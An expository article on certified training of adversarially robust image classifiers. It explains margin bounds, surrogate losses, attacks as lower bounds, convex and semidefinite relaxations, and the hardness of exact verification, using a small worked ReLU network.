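# Upper bounds on the worst-case margin as training losses for adversarially robust classifiers

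## Margins, perturbations and the worst-case loss

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust at an input if no change below a chosen size produces one. Training a robust classifier would ideally lower its loss under the worst allowed change to each training input. No efficient method is known for computing this worst-case loss for neural networks, so training methods use a computable substitute. Certified training uses an upper bound, which is provably never below the worst-case loss. The same bound can later be used to prove that the trained classifier is robust at a given input.

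### Scores, margins and the epsilon-ball

A classifier computes one score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Write $f_j(x)$ for the score of class $j$ at input $x$, and $y$ for the correct class. The margin of a wrong class $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = f_j(x) - f_y(x).$$

The prediction is correct when every margin is negative. A margin of zero is a tie and counts as an error. The sign convention varies between papers. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, so lower bounds in that paper correspond to upper bounds under the definition above.

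The allowed perturbed inputs form the epsilon-ball, the set of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. With the maximum norm, the usual choice for images, each coordinate may move independently by at most $\epsilon$. The ball is a crude but precisely defined stand-in for changes too small to notice. The worst-case margin of class $j$ is the largest value of $m_j$ over the ball. The worst-case error is 1 if any worst-case margin is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) prove that, ties aside, this equivalence holds for any classifier, so the search for an adversarial example splits into one maximisation per wrong class.

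### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two classes and two hidden ReLU units. A ReLU unit returns its input when that is positive and 0 when it is not. The network computes

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 + h_2 - 2.5.$$

We can read $h_1 + h_2$ as the score of the wrong class and 2.5 as a constant score for the correct one. The unperturbed input is $(0, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$, so the ball is the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. At the centre, both hidden units are 0, so the margin is −2.5.

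The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles of equal area, and within each triangle the margin is a linear function.

| Triangle | Margin | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| right, $x_1 \ge \lvert x_2\rvert$ | $2x_1 - 2.5$ | −0.5 |
| top, $x_2 \ge \lvert x_1\rvert$ | $x_1 + x_2 - 2.5$ | −0.5 |
| bottom, $x_2 \le -\lvert x_1\rvert$ | $x_1 - x_2 - 2.5$ | −0.5 |
| left, $x_1 \le -\lvert x_2\rvert$ | $-2.5$ | −2.5 |

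The worst-case margin is therefore −0.5, attained at every point on the right-hand edge of the square. Since this is negative, the network is robust at $(0,0)$.

### From the error to a loss

The goal is to reduce the worst-case error, but gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. Suppose training could adjust the constant 2.5, and call it $b$. The worst-case margin is then $2 - b$, so the error is 1 for every $b$ up to 2 and 0 for every larger $b$. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. At $b = 1$, for example, the gradient is zero even though raising $b$ above 2 would eliminate the error. The same happens with any weight in any network, because a tiny change to a weight almost never flips a prediction.

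The standard remedy is a surrogate loss, a function with useful slopes that lies above the error. Two are common:

$$\text{hinge} = \max\big(0,\, 1 + \max_j m_j\big), \qquad \text{cross-entropy} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{m_j}\Big),$$

where $j$ runs over the wrong classes. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever some margin is zero or more. Cross-entropy with the natural logarithm equals only 0.69 at a tie between two classes, so strictly it bounds the error after division by $\log 2$, a constant factor that does not move the minimum. In the example network the cross-entropy is 0.079 at the centre of the square and 0.474 on the right-hand edge; the hinge loss is 0 and 0.5.

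Putting the surrogate and the ball together gives the objective that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\delta$ for the change to the input and $L$ for the surrogate loss. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss at one training input, and the outer minimum is over the weights, as in ordinary training. If one can compute the inner maximum and it is small enough, one can guarantee that no allowed change will fool the network at that input.

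### Why the exact maximum is out of reach

A concave function is easy to maximise because it has a single peak. The loss of a neural network, as a function of its input, is not concave and can have many separate peaks and flat regions. The table above avoided this problem by treating each on-off combination of the two ReLU units separately. With $n$ units, the same method can need $2^n$ cases, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex*. Their solver postpones the case splits and often avoids them. They used it to prove several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each.

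They also argued that the underlying question is NP-complete. Loosely, this means that a fast method for all ReLU networks would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof had gaps. For example, it used a misclassified input as evidence that a computer can check quickly, without showing that such an input has a short enough description. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the argument by using the on-off state of each unit as the evidence. Checking it then only requires solving a linear program. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, like the example network.

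A construction from graph theory makes the difficulty concrete. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network with one input per node of a graph and two ReLU units per edge:

$$g(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} \big[\text{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \text{ReLU}(x_j - x_i)\big] = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} |x_i - x_j|.$$

Let each input range from 0 to 1, which is an epsilon-ball of radius 0.5. With the other inputs fixed, $g$ is convex in each input, so we can always move that input to 0 or 1 without lowering $g$. Some maximum therefore lies at a corner of the cube. A corner splits the nodes into those set to 0 and those set to 1, and $g$ counts the edges between the two groups. For a triangle, the maximum is 2. For a general graph, finding the maximum is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard, so an exact maximiser for small ReLU networks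 would solve that problem too.

Later papers show that the problem stays hard in restricted and approximate versions. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved hardness for every set of inputs that contains an open region. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves NP-completeness for networks with a single input and four units per layer. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, showed that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. So unless P equals NP, no margin bound computable in polynomial time can stay within a fixed factor of the true maximum on all networks.

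These results all concern the hardest networks. Soltanalian's main theorem gives some evidence that the hard cases are not just rare coincidences of the weights. Under a standard complexity assumption, even after small random noise is added to every weight, no exact verifier is fast on average for every starting network. The theorem leaves open whether typical trained networks are hard to verify. Running time is also a practical obstacle to using exact methods in training. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, noted that exact methods at the time could take hours on a single input for networks with a few hundred hidden units. Training would need that computation for each input at every step.

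### Attacks bound the worst case from below

One approach is to search the ball for an input with high loss and train on that input. The loss at any point of the ball is at most the worst-case loss, so such a search, called an attack, always gives a lower bound on it.

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

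$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, this single step finds the exact worst case because the gradient is the same everywhere, but for a network the result can be far from the worst case. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and after each step moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to the boundary.

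Mądry and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The runs ended at many different points, but with nearly equal losses and no outliers. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist, since the experiments show only that gradient methods have trouble finding them.

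A gradient search can fail in the example network. If PGD starts in the left triangle, where $x_1 < -|x_2|$, both hidden units are off, so the gradient is exactly zero and the attack stays where it began, at a margin of −2.5. That triangle is a quarter of the ball. From the other three triangles, the steps lead uphill to −0.5. Five independent random starts would all fail about once in a thousand attempts, so a few restarts are enough to fix the problem here, but there is no guarantee that they would be for a network with thousands of inputs. FGSM also fails from the centre, where both units are at their kink, because software normally sets the slope there to zero and the attack does not move.

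An attack can also fail by maximising the wrong quantity. Robey and colleagues point out that the input with the highest cross-entropy need not be misclassified. Suppose there are ten classes and, at one point of the ball, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one rival 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. At a second point it gives the correct class 0.49 and one rival 0.51. The cross-entropy is 2.21 at the first point and 0.71 at the second, so an attack that maximises the loss selects the first, where the prediction is still correct, and misses the adversarial example at the second. Robey and colleagues recommend maximising the margins instead. With two classes, as in the example network, maximising the cross-entropy is equivalent to maximising the margin.

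### Loose lower bounds and loose upper bounds

The other way round the problem is a relaxation. It replaces the set of values that the network can produce over the ball by a larger set that is easier to optimise over. The maximum over the larger set cannot be smaller than the true one, so the result is a margin bound: a computable number that is never below the worst-case margin. For the example network any number from −0.5 upwards is a valid margin bound, and any such number below zero is a certificate, a proof that the ball contains no misclassified point. Evaluating a suitable surrogate loss at the margin bounds gives a bound loss, and the three quantities then stand in a fixed order:

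$$\text{attack loss} \;\le\; \text{worst-case loss} \;\le\; \text{bound loss}.$$

The attack loss approximates the worst-case loss from below, and the bound loss approximates it from above. Raghunathan and colleagues argued that the choice between them matters a good deal during training. Gradient descent can reduce the attack loss either by lowering the worst-case loss or by widening the gap between the two, which makes the network harder to attack by that method but no safer. It can reduce the bound loss either by lowering the worst-case loss or by shrinking the bound's excess over it, which makes the bound more accurate. An optimiser therefore drifts towards weights where the approximation is loose if it minimises a lower bound, and away from such weights if it minimises an upper bound.

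Lowering the constant in the example network from 2.5 to 1.5 raises the worst-case margin to +0.5, so the point is no longer robust. An attack that starts in the left triangle still gives a margin of −1.5 and a cross-entropy of 0.20, while the true worst-case cross-entropy is 0.97. Training on that attacked point would update only the constant and not the weights responsible, because both hidden units are off and the gradient is zero for every weight into or out of them.

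Full-scale networks can fail in a similar way when trained on FGSM alone. Their robustness against FGSM stays high while their robustness against PGD collapses to about 0%. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) discusses this failure, which is usually called catastrophic overfitting. PGD training holds up much better because stronger attacks leave a smaller gap between the loss they find and the worst-case loss, so the argument against lower bounds is strongest for weak attacks.

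Raghunathan and colleagues compared two networks of the same architecture on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.1$. They trained one on their own bound, which comes from semidefinite programming, and the other on a bound from linear programming. Each bound limits the share of test images that any attack could get misclassified.

| Network trained on | Error under PGD | Semidefinite bound | Linear-programming bound |
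|---|---|---|---|
| semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound is informative on the network trained to minimise it and nearly useless on the other. Since the error under PGD is 22% or less for both networks, the figures of 93% and 99% probably reflect loose bounds more than fragile networks. Training each network to minimise a bound made that bound fairly tight for that network.

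Training on an upper bound of the worst-case loss steers the optimiser away from networks whose bounds are loose. This makes the trained network easier to certify, but it also steers the optimiser away from networks that are robust but hard to bound. De Palma reports that adversarially trained networks, which are trained on attack losses, still have better ordinary accuracy and better resistance to known attacks than certifiably trained ones. However, verifiers fail to certify the adversarially trained networks in reasonable time. The most successful recent methods therefore combine an attack loss with a bound loss.

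## How a margin bound becomes a loss bound

Suppose we have a margin bound $U_j$ for every wrong class $j$, so that $m_j(x') \le U_j$ at every point $x'$ of the epsilon-ball. The next three sections explain how to compute these bounds. The bound loss is a surrogate loss evaluated at the bounds, and for most common surrogates it is at least the worst-case loss. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, proved this for margin bounds that come from linear programming, but the argument works for any margin bounds.

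### The inequality step by step

Let $L(z, y)$ be a loss that depends on the vector $z$ of class scores and on the correct class $y$. The proof needs two properties:

- **Translation invariance:** adding the same number to every score leaves the loss unchanged.
- **Monotonicity:** raising the score of a wrong class, with the other scores fixed, never lowers the loss.

Because the loss is translation invariant, it stays the same at any point $x'$ of the ball if we subtract the correct class's score from all the scores. The entry for the correct class becomes 0, and the entry for each wrong class $j$ becomes $f_j(x') - f_y(x')$, which is the margin $m_j(x')$. For example, if the scores are 4, 1 and 3 and the first class is correct, the new vector is 0, −3 and −1.

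Next, replace each margin by its bound $U_j$, one class at a time. Each replacement raises an entry or leaves it alone, so by monotonicity the loss cannot fall. Writing $m(x')$ and $U$ for the two vectors, each with 0 in the place of the correct class, we get

$$L(f(x'), y) = L(m(x'), y) \le L(U, y).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $x'$, so the inequality also holds at the worst point of the ball:

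$$\max_{x' \text{ in the ball}} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; L(U, y).$$

The right-hand side is the bound loss, which Wong and Kolter call the robust loss. (Their printed proof transposes the matrix that does the subtraction, but this slip does not affect the result.)

A crude method that bounds each score separately would give a range around zero for the correct class's score minus itself, and the top of that range is positive. A positive entry for the correct class lowers the cross-entropy, so the result might no longer be an upper bound. De Palma therefore sets this entry to 0.

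### Which losses qualify

Cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the 0-1 error all have both properties. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) writes cross-entropy and the hinge loss in terms of the class scores, which makes the check easy:

$$\text{cross-entropy} = \ln \sum_i e^{z_i} - z_y, \qquad \text{hinge} = \max_{j \ne y} \max\big(0,\; \kappa - (z_y - z_j)\big).$$

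Adding the same constant to every score changes neither loss, because the constant cancels between the two terms of the cross-entropy and the hinge loss contains only differences of scores. Neither loss decreases when a wrong class's score increases. The hinge loss in the previous section uses $\kappa = 1$.

A loss without translation invariance can break the inequality. Some classifiers treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and add up one logistic loss per class. That sum is monotone, but it depends on the scores themselves, not just their differences. On the right-hand edge of the square in the example network, the wrong class scores 2 and the correct class 2.5, so the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{2}) + \ln(1 + e^{-2.5}) = 2.21$. Putting the exact worst-case margin of −0.5 and a 0 for the correct class into the same formula gives 1.17, which is lower than this actual loss and so not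 an upper bound. Bounding each score separately, from above for the wrong classes and from below for the correct one, fixes this.

Monotonicity can also fail, as with the squared loss $(m + 1)^2$, which grows as the margin moves away from −1 in either direction. In the example network the margin ranges from −2.5 to −0.5. The squared loss is 0.25 at the upper end but 2.25 at the lower end, so an upper bound on the margin is not enough. Bounding the loss also requires a lower bound on the margin. The larger of the squares at the two bounds is then an upper bound on the loss, since a square over an interval is largest at one of the ends. De Palma uses this method for a training term that penalises the squared distance between the network's hidden features and those of a second, adversarially trained network. For each feature he takes the larger of the squared distances at the two ends of its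 interval, then adds these up.

### From the loss to the error

The 0-1 error is translation invariant and monotone, so the inequality applies to it directly. The worst-case error is at most 1 if some $U_j$ is zero or more, and it is 0 otherwise. Write $\mathbf{1}[\,\cdot\,]$ for a function that equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Then

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \mathbf{1}\big[\max_j U_j \ge 0\big] \le \max\big(0,\, 1 + \max_j U_j\big),$$

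$$\text{worst-case error} \le \mathbf{1}\big[\max_j U_j \ge 0\big] \le \frac{1}{\ln 2} \ln\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{U_j}\Big).$$

The second step in each line holds for the same reason that the two surrogates bound the error at ordinary margins. If some $U_j$ is at least 0, the sum of exponentials is at least 1, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$, and dividing it by $\ln 2$ gives at least 1.

Papers often leave out the factor $\ln 2$, sometimes for good reason. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) defines the logistic loss with a base-2 logarithm, which already includes the factor. The factor is also unnecessary if the classifier picks a class at random according to its predicted probabilities. If the correct class has probability $p$, the classifier errs with probability $1 - p$, which is at most the cross-entropy $-\ln p$. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification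 with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies classifiers that output probabilities, for which the adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is a lower bound on the risk under cross-entropy, without any constant. Converting a loss into an error rate does require the factor when the classifier always picks the top class and the loss uses natural logarithms.

The table gives the values for the example network. The last row uses a margin bound of 0.5, which comes from a linear relaxation of the network.

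| Margin | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy / ln 2 | Indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 (centre) | 0 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0 |
| −0.5 (exact worst case) | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.684 | 0 |
| 0.5 (margin bound) | 1.5 | 0.974 | 1.405 | 1 |

The loss computed from the margin bound is 0.974, a valid upper bound on the true worst-case loss of 0.474. The network is robust, but the margin bound is positive, so it does not certify that robustness.

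### The linear classifier, where the bound is exact

For a linear classifier no relaxation is needed. Let $w$ be the weight vector of the wrong class minus that of the correct class. Moving the input from $x$ to $x'$ changes the margin by $w \cdot (x' - x)$. Each coordinate can move by at most $\epsilon$, so it can add at most $\epsilon |w_i|$, and therefore

$$m(x') \le m(x) + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1, \qquad \lVert w \rVert_1 = \sum_i |w_i|.$$

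As Raghunathan and colleagues note, the input with coordinates $x_i + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(w_i)$ reaches this value, so the margin bound equals the worst-case margin. With two classes, the loss computed from this bound therefore equals the worst-case loss. With more classes, the cross-entropy bound can exceed the worst-case loss, because different wrong classes may reach their worst margins at different inputs.

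The formula also works in any region of input space where no ReLU unit switches on or off. In the example network, the ball around $(0.5, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.25$ lies entirely in the right-hand triangle, where the margin is $2x_1 - 2.5$. The margin at the centre is $-1.5$ and $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is 2, so the worst-case margin is $-1.5 + 0.25 \times 2 = -1$. The ball around $(0, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 1$ covers all four triangles, so no single weight vector describes the margin there.

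### The bound inside the loss, or beside it

Wong and Kolter train on the bound loss itself. Their objective is

$$\min_\theta \sum_n L\big(U(x_n), y_n\big),$$

where $n$ runs over the training inputs. Every term is at least as large as the worst-case loss at its input, so the sum is an upper bound on the total worst-case loss.

Raghunathan and colleagues use their bound differently. They bound the margin of a wrong class $j$ by $m_j(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{4} S_{jy}$, where $S_{jy}$ depends on the network's weights but not on the input. Ordinary training makes the first term more negative but gives little reason for $S_{jy}$ to be small. So they add it to the objective as a penalty:

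$$\min_\theta \sum_n L\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) + \sum_{i \ne j} \lambda_{ij} S_{ij}.$$

Here the loss uses the unperturbed inputs, and the penalty has one term per pair of classes, regardless of the number of training inputs. The constants $\lambda_{ij}$ set the strength of the penalty.

This objective is not in general an upper bound on the worst-case loss. With small constants it is close to the ordinary loss, which is a lower bound. Large enough constants would make it an upper bound, because raising every margin by at most $t$ raises the hinge loss or the cross-entropy by at most $t$. Adding $\tfrac{\epsilon}{4} \max_j S_{jy}$ to the ordinary loss of each input would therefore give an upper bound. But Raghunathan and colleagues chose their constants based on the network's error under PGD and did not require the total to be a bound. Certificates still take little extra computation, since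 they can use the values of $S_{jy}$ from training directly in the margin bound.

The two objectives also differ in which inputs they act on. When the margin bound $U$ is used inside a two-class cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to $U$ is $e^U / (1 + e^U)$. This slope is 0.62 at a bound of 0.5 but only 0.02 at a bound of −4, so an input whose bound is far below zero hardly affects training. A separate penalty applies with the same strength even after every training input has a certificate.

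In *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ni and colleagues (2020) put the margin bounds inside the cross-entropy and added penalties for looseness. One penalty measures how far the real network's margin falls below the bound at the input that is worst according to the relaxation. This shortfall is never negative, so adding it to the bound loss still gives an upper bound, though a higher one. They reported better certified accuracy with the penalties than without them in all their experiments, but cautioned that the shortfall can shrink without any improvement in the margin bound.

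### What a low average bound loss guarantees

Suppose training ends with an average bound loss of 0.3, measured as cross-entropy. Every training input without a certificate has a loss of at least $\ln 2$, so at most $0.3 / 0.693$, or 43%, of the inputs can lack one. Leaving out the division by $\ln 2$ would give a limit of 30%, which is too low. The real share could be much lower than 43%. For example, if one input has a loss of 30 and 99 have losses near zero, the average is still 0.3, but only 1% lack a certificate. It is better to check each input's margin bound and count the certificates.

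If the loss bounds for all training inputs sum to less than $\ln 2$, every input has a certificate. For 12 inputs, an average below 0.058 is enough. Wong and Kolter trained a network on 12 randomly placed points in a square with $\epsilon = 0.08$, and every point had a certificate.

The worst-case loss can rise even when the bound loss falls. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) states that minimising the upper bound "provably reduces the worst-case loss", which is too strong. Suppose we delete the second hidden unit of the example network and change the constant to 2.4, so that the margin is $h_1 - 2.4$. Since $h_1$ is at most 2 on the square, the largest margin is −0.4, reached at $(1,1)$. The bound loss falls from 0.974 to 0.513, but the true worst-case loss rises from 0.474 to 0.513. The inequality guarantees only that no point of the ball has a loss above the bound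 loss, which is 0.513 after the change.

The guarantee also covers only the inputs included in the average. The goal is a low expected worst-case loss over the whole distribution of inputs, which Zhao (2026) calls the robust risk in *From Approximation to Emergence*. As with an ordinary loss, a network can have a low bound loss on its training data and a much higher one on new data. A guarantee for new inputs requires computing the margin bounds again.

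### Reading a certificate

A test input with a known label has a certificate if the margin bounds of all wrong classes are negative. Wong and Kolter also accept a bound of exactly zero, but that would allow a tie. An input that the network misclassifies cannot get a certificate, because one of its margins is zero or more at the centre of the ball.

The share of test inputs without a certificate is an upper bound on the error any attack within the ball can cause. Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.1$. It misclassified 1.80% of the test images when they were unperturbed and 4.11% under PGD, and 5.82% had no certificate. The true worst-case error is therefore between 4.11% and 5.82%, and the certified accuracy is 94.18%. For a conventionally trained network, the same method certified no test images, although PGD failed to fool the network on about 18%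 of them, which may or may not be robust.

Searching for the largest $\epsilon$ at which an input still has a certificate gives a lower bound on its distance to the nearest misclassified point. For a linear classifier with two classes, this bound is exactly $-m(x) / \lVert w \rVert_1$. In the example network, the worst-case margin around $(0,0)$ is $2\epsilon - 2.5$, so the true distance is 1.25. For correctly classified MNIST images, Wong and Kolter found certified distances of around 0.007 after conventional training and about 0.1 after training on their bound.

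When the label is unknown, the margin bounds can be computed with the predicted class in place of the correct one. If all the bounds are then negative, the prediction is the same everywhere in the ball. That prediction may still be wrong, but the input cannot be an adversarial copy of a correctly classified original within distance $\epsilon$. If it were, the original would lie in the ball around the copy and have the same prediction, so the copy would be correctly classified too. Flagging every input that fails this test therefore catches all such adversarial examples.

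The test also produces false alarms. Based on the MNIST figures above, between 4.0% and 5.8% of the unperturbed test images would fail it. An attacker can cause false alarms too. If an image has a certificate for $\epsilon = 0.1$, a copy at that distance is still correctly classified, but the ball around the copy extends up to 0.2 from the original, beyond the range of the original's certificate.

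## Margin bounds from gradients and weight norms

One way to bound a margin over the epsilon-ball is to take its value at the centre and add the most it can change within the ball. For a linear classifier, that change is exactly $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. A network's slope varies from point to point, so the same approach needs an upper limit on the slope. The limits that take the least computation depend only on the size of each layer's weights. Tighter limits also depend on how the layers combine.

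### Lipschitz constants

A function $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if its value never changes by more than $L$ times the distance moved:

$$|g(x') - g(x)| \le L \,\lVert x' - x \rVert \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

If $L_j$ is a Lipschitz constant for the margin of class $j$, then $m_j(x) + L_j \epsilon$ is a margin bound for the ball of radius $\epsilon$. Most work of this kind measures distance with the Euclidean norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_2$, which makes the ball round instead of square.

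Lipschitz constants multiply when we compose functions, so a network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. The constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. A ReLU has constant 1 because it never moves two values further apart.

Take a network with one hidden layer, first-layer weights $W$, and a vector $v$ that holds the output weights of the wrong class minus those of the correct class. A move of Euclidean length $r$ changes the margin by at most $\lVert v \rVert_2 \lVert W \rVert_2 \, r$. If the ball uses the maximum norm and there are $d$ inputs, its corners lie at Euclidean distance $\epsilon \sqrt{d}$ from the centre, so

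$$m(x') \;\le\; m(x) + \epsilon \sqrt{d}\, \lVert W \rVert_2 \lVert v \rVert_2 .$$

Raghunathan and colleagues call this the spectral bound. Replacing $\lVert W \rVert_2$ with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, gives a looser bound. The Frobenius norm is easier to compute and closely related to weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

In the example network, the rows of $W$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and $v = (1, 1)$. The matrix stretches every vector by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and $v$ has length $\sqrt{2}$. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $d = 2$, the spectral bound allows the margin to increase by $\sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2} \cdot \sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$. Replacing the spectral norm of $W$ with its Frobenius norm, which is 2, allows an increase of 4. The true worst-case increase is 2, from −2.5 to −0.5. Adding either bound to −2.5 gives a margin above zero,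 so neither certifies the point.

All the slack in the spectral bound comes from using a Euclidean ball in place of the square. For a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ around $(0,0)$, the product of norms allows an increase of $2r$, and the margin does rise by $2r$ at the point $(r, 0)$. But the smallest Euclidean ball that contains the square has radius $\sqrt{2}$ and includes $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, a point outside the square where the margin has risen by 2.83. With $d$ inputs, the square becomes a cube in $d$ dimensions, and the radius of the smallest ball containing it is $\sqrt{d}$ times half the cube's side. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28.

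### Following the gradient across the ball

A bound designed for the maximum norm avoids this conversion. Raghunathan and colleagues start from an exact formula. Moving in a straight line from $x$ to $x'$ changes the margin by the integral of its slope along the line:

$$m(x') = m(x) + \int_0^1 \nabla m\big(x + \tau (x' - x)\big) \cdot (x' - x)\, d\tau .$$

No coordinate of $x' - x$ exceeds $\epsilon$ in size, so the dot product is at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The whole line lies inside the ball, which gives

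$$m(x') \;\le\; m(x) + \epsilon \max_{z \text{ in the ball}} \lVert \nabla m(z) \rVert_1 .$$

The kinks of the ReLU units do no harm, because the gradient exists at almost every point.

The bound must use the maximum gradient norm over the ball, because a network can have a small gradient at the centre but a steep slope nearby. In the example network, again with $\epsilon = 1$ but with the centre at $(-0.5, 0)$, both units are off at the centre. The gradient there is zero, so a linear estimate of the worst-case margin is −2.5, but the margin is −1 at $(0.5, 1)$, a corner of the ball. The largest gradient norm in the ball is 2, which gives a valid bound of −0.5. This bound is loose because it applies the steepest slope to the whole path, although the margin is flat over the first quarter.

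### A quadratic program over activation slopes

Finding the largest gradient in the ball is still hard, but a network with one hidden layer has a convenient structure. The gradient is

$$\nabla m = W^\top \text{diag}(v)\, s,$$

where $s$ has one entry per hidden unit: 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The input affects the gradient only through $s$. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore drop the input and let each entry of $s$ take any value between 0 and 1. The sum of absolute values of a vector is also its largest dot product with a vector $t$ whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Writing $A = W^\top \text{diag}(v)$, we get

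$$m(x') \le m(x) + \epsilon\, Q, \qquad Q = \max_{t \in [-1,1]^d,\; s \in [0,1]^n} t^\top A\, s ,$$

where $n$ is the number of hidden units.

The expression is linear in $s$ when $t$ is fixed, and linear in $t$ when $s$ is fixed. Its maximum therefore occurs where every entry of $s$ and $t$ takes an extreme value. The example network has only four such choices of $s$, one for each triangle. The gradient is $(2, 0)$ with both units on, $(1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$ with one on, and $(0, 0)$ with neither on. The three nonzero gradients all have $\ell_1$ norm 2, so $Q = 2$ and the margin bound is −0.5, which equals the exact worst case.

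$Q$ depends only on the weights, so it can be computed once and used for every input. However, it includes combinations of on and off units that may never occur in the ball. Around $(-1, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.25$, both units stay off and the margin stays at −2.5, but the bound is $-2.5 + 0.25 \times 2 = -2$. In a large network, many combinations may not occur for any input.

### The semidefinite relaxation

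The number of extreme values to check doubles with each added unit or input. The problem closely resembles maximum cut, which Goemans and Williamson approximated in 1995 with a semidefinite program, a convex problem whose unknown is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Raghunathan and colleagues apply the same method to the margin problem.

First, substitute $s = (\mathbf{1} + r)/2$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so that every unknown lies between −1 and 1:

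$$Q = \max_{t,\, r} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\, t^\top A\, (\mathbf{1} + r).$$

At the maximum, we can take each unknown to be +1 or −1. The relaxation replaces each unknown, and the constant 1, with a unit vector in a higher-dimensional space, and replaces products with dot products. If all the vectors lie on one line, we recover the original problem, so the relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original one.

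Let $P$ be the table of all the dot products. It has ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and the objective is linear in it. With the entries in the order constant, $t$, $r$, the increase is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{4} \max_P \, \langle M, P \rangle, \qquad M = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & (A\mathbf{1})^\top & 0 \\ A\mathbf{1} & 0 & A \\ 0 & A^\top & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\langle M, P \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Raghunathan and colleagues allow the diagonal entries of $P$ to be at most 1, which leaves the maximum unchanged.

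For the example network, let $u$ be the vector that replaces the constant 1. The quantity to maximise is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\, t_1 \cdot (2u + r_1 + r_2) + t_2 \cdot (r_1 - r_2) \,\big].$$

The best $t_1$ and $t_2$ point along the vectors that they multiply, which leaves half the sum of those vectors' lengths. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ lie at equal angles $\theta$ on either side of $u$, this half-sum is $1 + \cos\theta + \sin\theta$. Its maximum over all arrangements is $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$, reached at $\theta = 45$ degrees. The margin bound is −0.09, just low enough to certify the point.

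Raghunathan and colleagues print a matrix that couples the constant to $r$ instead of $t$, which contradicts their preceding equation. The printed and correct matrices both give 2.41 for the example network because its $A$ is symmetric. But for a network with a single hidden unit, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, on the same square, the margin can rise by 2. The correct matrix gives 2, but the printed one gives 1, which is not an upper bound.

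| Method | Largest increase | Margin bound | Bound loss (cross-entropy) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact, and quadratic program | 2 | −0.50 | 0.47 | yes |
| semidefinite program | 2.41 | −0.09 | 0.65 | yes |
| spectral norm | 2.83 | 0.33 | 0.87 | no |
| Frobenius norm | 4 | 1.50 | 1.70 | no |

Grothendieck's inequality implies that the semidefinite value is always less than 1.79 times $Q$. This is consistent with the hardness results for approximating the worst-case margin, because $Q$ itself can be far larger than the true increase.

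### Why any dual value is a valid bound

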